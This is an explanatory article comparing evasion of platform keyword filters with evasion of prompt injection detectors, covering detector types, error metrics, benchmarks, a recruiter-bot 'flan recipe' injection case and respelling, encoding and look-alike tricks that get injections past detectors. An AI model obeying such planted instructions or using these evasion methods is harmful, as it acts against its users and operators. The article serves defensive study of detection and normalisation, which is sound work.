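# What evasion of platform keyword moderation predicts for prompt injection detectors

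## How keyword moderation and prompt injection detection work

Social media platforms, games and chat services screen much of what people write with keyword lists, which are sets of words or tags that a platform blocks, hides or flags wherever they appear. When a list catches their posts, people often write about the same subject in different words. They may use a lexical variant, which is a respelling of a listed word that readers still recognise, or a coded term, which has a special meaning that only people who share a convention know. "Algospeak" is the usual name for words that users alter or replace because they believe automated moderation would catch the originals.

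AI agents, like platforms, now have filters. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by searching a mailbox, opening web pages or filling in forms. The text these tools return may contain a stranger's instructions. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. A prompt injection detector is a rule set or model that labels text as injection or harmless, before or after the agent's model reads it. An attacker can reword an injection, much as a platform user can reword a post. How far the platforms' experience applies to detectors depends first on how each kind of filter works and on what a reworded text must still achieve after it gets past the filter.

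### Keyword lists, step by step

The chat service Discord lets each community's moderators filter keywords with a tool named AutoMod. They can enter three lists of up to 1,000 keywords each and switch on Discord's own lists of slurs, sexual content and severe profanity. By default, AutoMod looks for exact matches, ignoring capitalization but not spacing, so a two-word entry does not match the same two words run together. Discord's developer reference page, *Auto Moderation*, explains that moderators can use asterisks to make an entry match the beginning of a word, the end of a word, or any stretch of text. Looser matching flags more innocent words. For example, an entry for "cat" with an asterisk on both sides also flags "locate" and "scathing".

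Instead of listing every variation of a word, moderators can write a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. Discord explains it as a bunch of keywords packed into one. An allow list permits harmless words that the pattern would otherwise catch, and moderators can exempt particular roles and channels.

Matching works better if the software first normalises the text, which means converting it to a standard form. The simplest case is ignoring capitals. Instagram went further with Hidden Words, its filter for comments and message requests. *Updates to How We Protect Our Community from Abuse* (Instagram, 2022) says the company improved the filter's handling of deliberate misspellings, such as a "1" in place of an "i".

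The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for computer text, defines a more general method in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025). Software converts each string into a "skeleton" by splitting accented letters into letter and accent, deleting characters that are normally invisible, replacing each remaining character with a standard look-alike, and then repeating the splitting step. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical, so a word in Cyrillic letters that looks like "scope" matches the English word. The method has limits as a moderation tool. The Consortium designed it for identifiers such as domain names and warns that it can be overly inclusive. Its table is also based on visual shape, so the digit 1 becomes a lower-case L, and a filter that should treat "1" as "i" needs a separate rule.

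Platforms respond to a match in ways that differ widely in severity. Discord can block the message before anyone sees it, alert the moderators, or temporarily bar the author from posting. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces filtered chat text with # signs. Instagram also warns people when its systems rate their comment as possibly offensive and asks them to reconsider it.

A subtler measure is to hide posts from search without removing them. Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr began doing this in 2012, after the press criticized posts that promoted eating disorders. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) describes four outcomes of searching for a moderated tag on Instagram: no results, only 36 "top posts", a false notice that no posts exist yet, or a public service announcement ahead of the results. Tumblr also showed an announcement, but users could scroll past it to all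 the results. Platforms can also limit a text's reach outside search. Consumer Reports explains that when a Facebook comment matches a profile owner's keyword list, only the commenter and the commenter's friends can still see it.

Few large platforms rely on keyword lists alone. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming service Twitch, describes a machine-learned chat filter used alongside a blocklist that each streamer fills in. Lists remain in use because they take little computing power and anyone can see why a message matched. They are also tedious to maintain. A creator quoted in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of ableist abuse, was constantly adding variations to hers. Lists also miss posts that don't contain a listed item. Only 779 of the 2,612 Instagram and Tumblr posts that Gerrard analysed carried any hashtag, so a list of banned hashtags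 could not have caught the rest.

### Prompt injection and the place of the detector

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists what typically goes into that sequence: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever those tools return. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions the model should follow from material it should only summarise or sort. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, alluding to SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes a stranger's input as part of a command. Language models have no equivalent of the fix that keeps commands and data apart in databases.

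A prompt injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in text that the model will later read for someone else. The Daily Dot's *Can't believe this actually works* (2025) describes a harmless indirect injection. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that software was writing the recruitment emails he received, so he added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to set its instructions aside and include a recipe for flan. He soon received a recruiter's email containing a flan recipe. Mattis had wrapped the line in code-like tags, but The Daily Dot reports him saying that they weren't valid code and that models don't need proper formatting. According to Tom's Hardware, another user got recruiters' bots to write in Old English and address him as "My Lord".

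*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *target task*, which is what the application should do, from the *injected task*, which is what the planted text asks for. Here, the target task is writing to a candidate, and the injected task is providing a recipe.

A detector tries to block injected text before the model reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The user gives the agent a task, the agent calls a tool, and the tool returns text such as an email, a calendar entry or a product record. The detector scores that text before it enters the agent's context, which is everything the model sees when it decides on the next step. The system lets low-scoring text through. If the score is high, it drops the text or halts the task and asks a person. This repeats at every tool call, so one task may involve many verdicts.

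This arrangement makes detectors easy to adopt because it requires no change to the agent or its model, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do. Other defences train the model to ignore instructions found in data, or restrict what the agent may do regardless of what it has read. Sheltron, which makes a small detector for agents, describes its product as a security signal and says that permissions still need to be enforced when the agent acts.

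### Measuring errors

Most detectors give a text *x* a risk score D(*x*) and flag it when the score reaches a threshold. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Prompt Guard 2*, a detector from Meta, shows a typical output, with the probability that the text is malicious and a verdict of valid or invalid.

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of injections that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Because an agent reads far more harmless text than injected text, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 tool outputs and 10 contain injections. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 8 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. At a 10% false positive rate, it raises 99 false alarms. Liu therefore compares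 detectors by their recall at the threshold that gives each one a 1% false positive rate.

*AUC*, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC can mislead because it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. When Liu gave Sheltron's detector the user's request along with the tool output, AUC on one test set rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

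*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the injected instruction has its intended effect on the agent. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the model's response materially follows the injected behaviour, and excludes responses that only quote, translate, warn about or refuse it.

Success rates for prompt injection vary widely with the setting. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested injections from real web pages in 5,200 trials on 13 models that were summarising pages. Success peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and stayed between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. In StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark that Rijo describes, indirect injections against two web agents succeeded between 42% and 68% of the time. The gap is less surprising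 given that StakeBench used attacks researchers designed for the test, while the first study used injections found on websites.

### Families of detector

**Pattern rules** are the detectors most similar to keyword lists. They search for phrasings common in known injections, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports that they are fast and highly precise on known wording but miss paraphrases. They also match text *about* injection. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further internet scans for 3,963 indicator phrases and got 31,206 matches. Inspection showed that 15,387 were real injections. The rest were typically tutorials, documentation and news articles about the subject. Rules remain in use as a first pass that takes little compute, though Rebuff, an early project of this kind, closed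 to further development in May 2025.

**Small fine-tuned classifiers** learn from labelled examples instead. Developers fine-tune a compact language model, usually with well under a billion parameters, to distinguish injections from harmless text. The security company Protect AI released versions in 2023 and 2024. PIGuard, from Li, Liu, Zhang and Xiao, followed in 2025 with a training method meant to reduce false alarms on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in two sizes, which the company labels 86M and 22M after their millions of parameters. It classifies text as "benign" or "malicious", up to 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split longer texts into segments and scan each one.

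In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen open detectors, including the most downloaded ones and four from 2026 (Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender, Sheltron and Prismor). On tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated office, bank and travel desk for testing agents, Horizon-Labs reached 82.2% recall at 1% false positives, Wolf Defender 73.8%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 69.4%, PIGuard 2.1% and Protect AI's second version 0.5%. The order changes on other test data, but Protect AI's models and PIGuard now belong to an older generation for this purpose, while Prompt Guard 2 still performs reasonably well. Liu did not test closed commercial detectors. Old models also remain in circulation; Meta advises developers to move off the first Prompt Guard, yet the download counter for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* stands at about 4.5 million.

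**A language model as judge** needs no special training. The developer gives a general-purpose model the user's request and one tool output, and asks whether the output contains an attempt to steer the assistant towards anything beyond the request. Liu used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters caught between 54% and 78% of injections on two agent benchmarks, again at 1% false positives. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well a leading model of late 2026 would judge. The usual objection is cost, since the judge has to run once for every tool output.

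**Classifiers on internal activations** use the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations at one layer for the last token of the input. At matched false positive rates, the probes detected more indirect attacks and attacks on agents than Prompt Guard 2 or a Llama model acting as judge. Their AUC was 0.996 under ordinary testing but lower on datasets absent from training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes probes as increasingly common runtime monitors. In its experiments, appending a short instruction to classify the input raised AUC on unfamiliar data by up to about 4 points. Some detectors need no training. *PVDetector* (2026) cites one, Attention Tracker, which uses the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs how much each part of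 the text bears on the others. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, which operators of open-weight models have and customers of closed models generally lack.

**Hidden test signals** use a model's susceptibility to injection to detect attacks. In known-answer detection, a separate language model receives an instruction to repeat a secret random key and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being checked. If the key is missing from the output, the text has probably diverted the model, and the system flags it. DataSentinel improves on this by making the detection model *more* susceptible to injection. Its training alternates between optimising injections to evade the detection model while still misleading the agent's model, and adjusting the detection model to catch them. Liu and colleagues reported that DataSentinel had false positive rates near zero and missed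 at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks. Ordinary known-answer detection missed up to 21% and had false positive rates as high as 10%. DataSentinel does less well when the injected task is the same as the target task, for example when planted text tries to change a spam filter's answer without giving it a different task. Munirathinam's open-source toolkit includes a decoy tool that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to call it is a warning sign.

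### The condition that both settings share

A keyword list fits the same notation as a detector. D(*x*) is 1 if the normalised text contains a listed word and 0 if it does not, and any threshold *t* between the two will do. In both settings an evasive text *x* works only if

1. D(*x*) < *t*, so the filter lets it through, and
2. the receiver still understands *x* and acts on it.

The receiver is the person or model that must interpret the text correctly for it to work. On a platform this is the human audience, and in a prompt injection it is the agent's model. "Acting" on a post may simply mean reading it as the author intended.

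An evasion attempt succeeds only if the text passes the filter and the receiver then acts on it, so the probability of success is the probability of passing multiplied by the probability that the receiver acts on a text that has passed. If a fifth of an author's rewordings pass and the model follows a tenth of those, 2% succeed. The second probability must be measured on texts that passed, because rewording affects both probabilities. A respelling that isn't on any blocklist may also be impossible to read, and an instruction vague enough to look harmless may not give the agent anything definite to do. A filter's recall alone is not enough to determine how much protection it gives, because some of the texts it misses would have failed anyway.

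How much the two conditions conflict depends on how similar the filter is to the receiver. A keyword list and a human reader have almost nothing in common, so many spellings that people can understand don't match the list. In known-answer detection, at the other extreme, the filter is itself a language model, so text that would redirect the agent is likely to redirect the filter too.

### Where the settings differ

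A user who evades keyword moderation on a platform still needs an audience. Gerrard found that users signalled their interest in eating disorders through pseudonyms, profile texts and shared codes, which only works if enough other people recognise the signals. An injection has no such audience, so Mattis did not need a community that knew what the flan line was for.

Platforms also differ in how much authors learn about the filtering. Discord tells the author that the community has blocked a message. Roblox players see the # signs at once, and *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) records them retyping the same word in another spelling. Instagram users don't find out when Hidden Words hides their comments. Someone who plants an injection on a web page normally gets no notice from the detector, although the agent's behaviour may reveal the result, as the recruiter's email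 did. An attacker who can download the same detector can also test wordings against it in private.

Another difference is that a community that wants to keep talking must get posts past moderation day after day, while an attacker may need only one successful injection. Rijo cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a single crafted email to extract a user's data.

Many of the people who evade moderation or plant injections are not attackers in the ordinary sense. Gerrard points out that some scholars value the moderated eating disorder communities as places of support. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had placed 78% of the injections. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyright, and about 3,100 to expose automated visitors. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to disrupt the systems reading the page, mostly by making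 them produce nonsense, so a site's own text isn't always benign. Google ran a similar search and sorted the matches with its Gemini model and then human reviewers. SecurityWeek reports that the findings included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

| | Keyword moderation | Prompt injection detection |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | People | The agent's language model |
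| Audience | Needed; readers must know or guess the meaning | Not needed |
| Feedback to the author | Ranges from an immediate notice (Discord, Roblox) to none (Instagram's Hidden Words) | Usually none from the detector; the agent's behaviour may reveal the result |
| Successes needed | Usually many, over a long period | Sometimes one |
| Legitimate authors | Common | Common on public web pages; not in attempts to steal data |

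## Misspelling and character substitution

The easiest way to get a word past a keyword list is to change its spelling and rely on readers to recognise it. People repeat letters, delete letters that readers can fill in, put dots or spaces between letters, or substitute digits and symbols, as in "p0l1ce". Some use a character from another alphabet that readers can't distinguish from the original but software treats as a different letter. Others write a sound-alike, such as "seggs" for "sex".

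### Edit distance

The *Levenshtein edit distance* between a word and its respelling is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Turning "sex" into "seggs" takes three edits: replacing the x with a g, inserting another g, and inserting an s. Two edits aren't enough, because both would have to be insertions to add two letters, and the x would remain.

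Software finds the minimum by filling in a table. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and

d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two letters match and 1 if they don't. The options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The answer appears in the bottom right corner:

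| | – | s | e | g | g | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A moderator could block everything within a certain number of edits of a listed word, but this works badly for short words. Catching "seggs" requires a limit of 3, and every three-letter word in English is within 3 edits of "sex", because at most three letters need replacing. This method also counts changing an i to a 1 the same as changing it to a q, though most readers would recognize the original word only with the 1.

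Edit distance does not help when people replace the word altogether. "Unalive" is used to mean "die", but it is 5 edits from "die" and only 2 from "alive", which means the opposite. Readers understand it from its parts and its context, which edit distance does not measure.

### Altered captions in Chinese videos

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measured respelling in 200,913 Chinese movie-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels. In these videos, a narrator retells a film, with captions. Zhao chose them because they contain a lot of text and often deal with violence and sex. Seventy-three of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with many more followers, so the captions probably reflect worries about moderation on Chinese platforms more than on YouTube.

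Software extracted the captions from the video image. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 20 examples, then suggested altered terms and the words they stood for, and Zhao checked the suggestions by hand. The resulting dictionary contains 2,067 altered terms.

The study counts only alterations that replace Chinese characters with letters from Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese pronunciation in the Latin alphabet. A creator may replace one character of a word (精灵, "elf", becomes 精L), use only initials (公务员, "civil servant", becomes gwy), or spell the word out (嫌疑, "suspicion", becomes xianyi). These are 1, 3 and 6 edits from the originals, although the last shows the pronunciation most fully. Zhao left out split words, omitted words, emoji and euphemisms because they were too hard to detect cleanly, so the results are a lower bound.

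Even so, 79.83% of the channels and 15.14% of the videos contained altered terms. The dictionary's words appeared about 3.3 million times across all topics, but creators altered only 2.7% of those occurrences.

| Topic | Altered occurrences | Share of all occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.23% |
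| Police | 8,391 | 3.18% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.65% |
| Superlatives ("most", "first") | 10,082 | 1.79% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.10% |

A filter that matched just the ordinary spellings would still have found more than 94% of the words about killing. Only about 30% of channels and 9% of videos altered more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used. Zhao saw no consistent change over the months covered, though most of the channels dated only from 2024.

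Superlatives are on the list because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best". Most creators weren't advertising anything, and a Douyin vice-president has said the restriction applies only to e-commerce and that many circulating lists of sensitive words are rumours. Zhao also restored a 5% sample of the captions to their original wording and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words. Between them, the tools flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered and raised thousands of flags on words that creators had left alone. Zhao concludes that creators respond to the moderation they believe exists, regardless of what the platform does.

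The 498 videos with embedded advertisements had alteration rates 1.26 percentage points lower than videos without them, after allowing for caption length and follower count, although Zhao expected creators with money at stake to be more careful. For police words, the alteration rate was 1.33% in videos with ads and 3.33% in videos without ads that the same channels posted on the same day. For superlatives, which the platform and the law explicitly warn advertisers about, the rate was higher in the videos with ads, at 3.02% compared with 2.21%.

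### Early tests on toxicity classifiers

Machine-learned filters had trouble with respelling too. In 2017 Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine phrases from the service's demonstration page that had scored between 79% and 91%. They repeated or swapped letters in the abusive words, or put dots or spaces between the letters. The scores dropped to between 2% and 20%, although readers could still understand the insults.

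That test was small, with only nine phrases altered by hand. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) altered text automatically and ran it through seven hate speech classifiers, five based on whole words and two on short runs of characters. They reported F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall into a score between 0 and 1. When digits replaced letters, the word-based classifiers' scores fell from 0.43–0.76 to 0.00–0.19, while the character-based classifiers' scores fell from 0.75 to about 0.60.

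The difference comes from how the models represent text. A word-based model has a fixed vocabulary and treats everything outside it as the same unknown word, so changing one letter of an insult can remove all its information. A character-based model still uses the unchanged letters. Retraining on altered examples brought three of the five word-based models above their original scores and a fourth close to its original score. Retraining did not help them when Gröndahl and colleagues removed all the spaces from a comment, because the whole comment then became one unknown word.

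By then Perspective had improved. Gröndahl and colleagues entered Hosseini's nine altered phrases again and got scores between 38% and 94%. Their strongest method, which changed word boundaries and added friendly vocabulary, still lowered all nine to 37% or below. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since Hosseini's test, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2018 scores for the same phrases.

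In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a later Jigsaw model that has no fixed vocabulary. It reads text as bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters, and learns how to group them. They tested it on English comments after replacing between 10% and 50% of the letters with readable substitutes. Every model they tested got worse as the share rose, but theirs did best at each level. After further training on comments with 30% of letters altered, it regained its clean-text score, while a comparison model with a conventional vocabulary stayed 2.1 points of AUC below its own. Jigsaw first deployed the new model in December 2021 for ten added languages and kept the older models for existing languages, including English.

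Perspective API will shut down at the end of this month, after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers have used it for measurement as well as filtering, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what its closure means for that work.

### Normalisation and where it fails

Normalisation removes variants before the classifier runs, rather than teaching the classifier to recognise them, as retraining does. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) applied it to Perspective soon after Hosseini's test. Software restored the altered text to its original spelling, and Perspective then gave it the toxicity score it should have had. Normalisation works best when the alteration follows a fixed rule, such as always writing 0 for o, which one line of code can reverse. Typing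 errors vary more, and a spell-checker only partly restored the original scores of Gröndahl's classifiers.

The basic difficulty in normalising misspellings is ambiguity. In Zhao's captions, "s人" could stand for 杀人, "kill a person", or 死人, "dead person". A viewer can tell which is meant from the scene, but the caption alone doesn't give a normaliser enough information to choose. Hosseini and colleagues recommended spell-checking but warned that it might increase false alarms, because software that corrects misspelled insults can also turn a harmless unfamiliar word into an insult.

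Rules written for one language don't transfer well to another either. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) tested nine language models on altered Chinese text. OpenAI's o3-mini detected 91.8% of the toxic texts when they were unaltered, 57.1% when Pinyin initials replaced characters, and 48.6% when other characters with the same sound replaced them. Writing the text in traditional characters made almost no difference (92.1%), perhaps because models see so many traditional characters in training. These models are old by late 2026, so the order of difficulty is more useful than the exact rates. Korean has its own methods of disguise, which *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) turned into rules for generating training examples. Models trained on those examples handled disguised text better without getting worse on ordinary text.

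A substitution table misses new symbols until somebody adds them, and standard Unicode normalisation doesn't catch every lookalike. NFKC, a common form of normalisation, converts full-width Latin letters to ordinary ones but leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because it is a different character from the Latin "a" it resembles. Matching the two requires the skeleton method or a similar table.

### Respelled injections in PIDS-Bench

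Someone writing an injection can use all of these operations. The phrase search that Khodayari and colleagues ran across the web would miss most respelled injections, so it can't show how common they are. Researchers have measured how well detectors handle them. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) assembled 35,000 English prompts: 18,363 injections from three public datasets and a set of templates, and 16,637 harmless prompts, mostly paraphrases of public instruction data. They trained three detectors on part of this collection, one using word frequencies and two using small language models (DistilBERT and DeBERTa). They also tested four existing classifiers at their default thresholds.

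For the respelling test they took 405 injections that contained digits in place of letters, look-alike characters or invisible characters. The three detectors they had trained caught between 96.5% and 98.8% of these. That is good performance on known tricks only, since the training data contained the same kinds of alteration. The existing classifiers did as follows:

| Classifier | Recall, ordinary test injections | Recall, respelled injections | False positives, harmless security-related prompts |
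|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, second version | 85.8% | 90.6% | 8.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9% | 32.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 23.7% |

Three of the four detectors caught a larger share of the respelled injections than of the ordinary ones. Prompt Guard 2's recall was 4.5 percentage points lower on the respelled injections, which could be chance with 405 texts. It also missed most of the ordinary injections, so respelling explains little of its low recall. The comparison is rough because the respelled injections aren't altered copies of the ordinary ones and may have been easier to detect for other reasons.

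Strange characters may also help a detector. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven language models on disguised toxic posts and found that they reliably flagged posts disguised with emoticons, even though they had more trouble interpreting them. Unlike a keyword list, which can only match strings it contains, a detector can flag a text as suspicious without understanding it.

These rankings also differ greatly from Liu's on tool outputs, where Prompt Guard 2 did far better than Protect AI's detector. Much of PIDS-Bench consists of prompts typed to chatbots, and Liu chose thresholds differently, so neither set of numbers measures how good a detector is in general.

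The DeBERTa detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts on security and related subjects from public collections. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the higher rate isn't a forecast for normal traffic. Changing the threshold lowered it to 22.6% at best with F1 held at 0.95 or more. Adding 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data cut false positives from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but left the rate on the public ones at 31.0%. Their simple rule set, the closest thing in the study to a keyword list, caught 3.5% of the injections and flagged 22.9% of all the harmless security-related prompts.

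### When the agent's model reads more than the detector

PIDS-Bench counts an injection as successful once it passes the detector, whether or not the agent's model can understand it. The agent's greater ability to read altered text puts the defender at a disadvantage. Detectors are often small because they have to run on every tool output, while the agent's model is usually far larger and has been trained on far more misspelled, abbreviated and encoded text. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies injections by how they subvert a model, and one of its six classes covers changes to how legible the text is to inspection.

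*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) shows how a small model can fail, although it tested a detector of AI-written text, not injections. The detector was based on RoBERTa, a language model similar in age and type to those behind many injection classifiers. When look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, about 14 per text, 13% of the samples evaded detection. At 20%, the detection rate had fallen from 100% to 59%, and further substitution made almost no difference. The cause is probably similar to what made the word-based classifiers fail in 2018. Look-alike letters break familiar words into rare or unknown tokens that the detector has learned little about.

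Larger models can often recover the meaning of disguised words. Zhao relied on this when using GPT-4o to work out words from their Pinyin initials. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* found that some disguises disrupted detection, but the models could still largely reconstruct the message.

Injections can also take forms that would be useless on a platform, because an injection only has to be readable to the model. A respelled post has to remain readable to people, which limits how much its author can change. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes between hiding an injection from people (for example, with invisible text), hiding it from filters (for example, with encodings), and wording it to get around the model's own caution. An encoded instruction looks like a meaningless string to a person, but a capable model may decode it without being asked.

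Scanners vary in how many of these disguises they cover. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner for agents that make payments. It caught instructions disguised with look-alike letters, invisible characters or full-width letters, and instructions in several languages. It missed two common encodings, which it would have to decode before scanning, and only partly handled instructions split across several fields. Attackers can also layer encodings, so a scanner has to keep decoding and rescanning until the text stops changing.

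### Giving the detector and the model the same text

Normalisation is more powerful for agents than for keyword lists, because an agent's operator decides exactly which characters the model receives, while a platform can't control how people read. Many systems could, however, run the detector on the normalised text and then pass the original to the agent. If normalisation resolves an ambiguous spelling to the wrong word, the detector then scores a harmless sentence, while the agent's model may work out the intended one from context.

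Passing N(*x*) to both the detector and the agent closes that gap. Any two texts with the same normalised form then get the same verdict and have the same effect on the agent, so an attacker gains nothing from a difference that N removes. When N normalises a word incorrectly, the agent receives the wrong word too, and the instruction may no longer make sense.

Some tools already clean the model's input. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, strips control characters, invisible characters and characters that reverse text direction from untrusted content before it enters the prompt. It doesn't claim to stop injection completely. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in retrieved web content, Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to processing time. Normalisation could still miss look-alike characters inside blocks marked as code.

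The larger problem is damage to legitimate text. An agent may need a password, a file name or a line of code exactly as written. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes would garble ordinary Russian, and some invisible characters are needed to write Persian correctly or display combined emoji. A sensible approach is to remove only what the task doesn't need from the model's input, and to have the detector run further checks on text with other oddities, such as a word that mixes alphabets.

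Respelling will probably recur in injections because it takes almost no effort and an attacker, unlike a platform user, doesn't need other people to learn the new spelling. Operators can make much of it useless by normalising the text once and giving the same result to the detector and the agent. But a small detector may still be unable to read an encoding that survives normalisation, even though the agent can. For those cases the operator needs a decoder, a more capable detector, or a rule that keeps unreadable text from reaching the agent.

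## Euphemisms, coded terms and harmless-looking instructions

Software can often undo a respelling because part of the original word is still there. When people use a different word, none of the original is left to restore. Readers understand the new word because they have seen others use it in that sense or because the rest of the sentence makes the sense clear. A keyword list contains words but not the conventions or context that give them these meanings.

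### How coded terms work

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* uses Herbert Clark's theory of language as joint action to describe how heavily speakers can disguise their terms. Speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share with their audience. Algospeak is usually meant for a wide audience, so its users can't assume much common ground, and they lose readers if they disguise their terms too heavily. Members of a close community can use heavier disguise because they have learned the community's terms over many earlier conversations.

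Coded terms also differ in how noticeable they are to an outsider. A moderator who has never seen the replacement word "unalive" can at least tell that it is odd, and can add it to a keyword list without blocking much else. Ordinary words with a second meaning are harder to block. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of "pot", which can mean marijuana or a container, and "heater", which can mean a firearm or a household appliance. Listing them would also block posts about cooking and heating.

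A dog whistle is a term that sounds harmless to the public but has a second, usually hostile meaning for a particular group. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "soy", which most people know as a bean product but some political circles use to mock liberal men as weak. Outsiders can often tell that a drug euphemism stands for something, even if they don't know what. They may never suspect a dog whistle, because its innocent meaning makes sense in context, and the writer can deny having meant anything else.

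### Finding coded terms from context

Older software represented each word by a single set of numbers, based on all the sentences it appeared in. If most posts containing "ice" were about frozen water, they drowned out the few about methamphetamine. Zhu and colleagues instead used BERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the sentence around it. Their method starts from a list of known terms, such as the formal names of drugs:

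1. Collect the sentences that contain a known term, and blank out the term.
2. Have BERT guess the missing word, and keep the sentence only if a known term is among the top five guesses. This removes sentences such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", where almost any noun fits.
3. Score every word in BERT's vocabulary by how well it fits the remaining blanks.

If h(c, m) is the probability that BERT assigns to word c in blanked sentence m, the score is

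w(c) = Σₘ h(c, m)

A word that fits many sentences about drugs gets a high score even if nobody has listed it as a drug term.

The researchers applied this method to 1.27 million Reddit posts about drugs and dark-web markets, 2.89 million posts from the social network Gab for sexual terms, and 310,898 posts for weapons. At best, 40–45% of the top 20 candidates appeared in reference lists of euphemisms. The true share was somewhat higher, because the method also found euphemisms that the lists lacked. Zhu and colleagues could not measure recall, since a listed word might occur in the posts only in its ordinary sense. Moderators would therefore need to check the short list of candidates themselves rather than use it as an automatic filter. The method also requires that a community has used its terms often, because BERT learned the local usage from the same posts.

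A second program predicted which drug a euphemism stood for. From a single sentence it picked the right one of 33 names 24% of the time, against 3% by chance, so it combined its predictions across many sentences. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) presents a later drug-jargon detector, JEDIS, which learns from the context of a term instead of the term itself. JEDIS outperformed earlier methods on two hand-labelled datasets and handled unfamiliar terms better.

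Kruk and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could recognise dog whistles in 100 sentences, half of which contained one. GPT-4 answered correctly for 85.0% of them without examples, and Google's Gemini did so for 86.7% with a few examples. Sixty-two crowd workers averaged 66.8%. Explaining the term was harder, with Gemini choosing the correct definition 73.5% of the time when given examples and the workers 47.3%.

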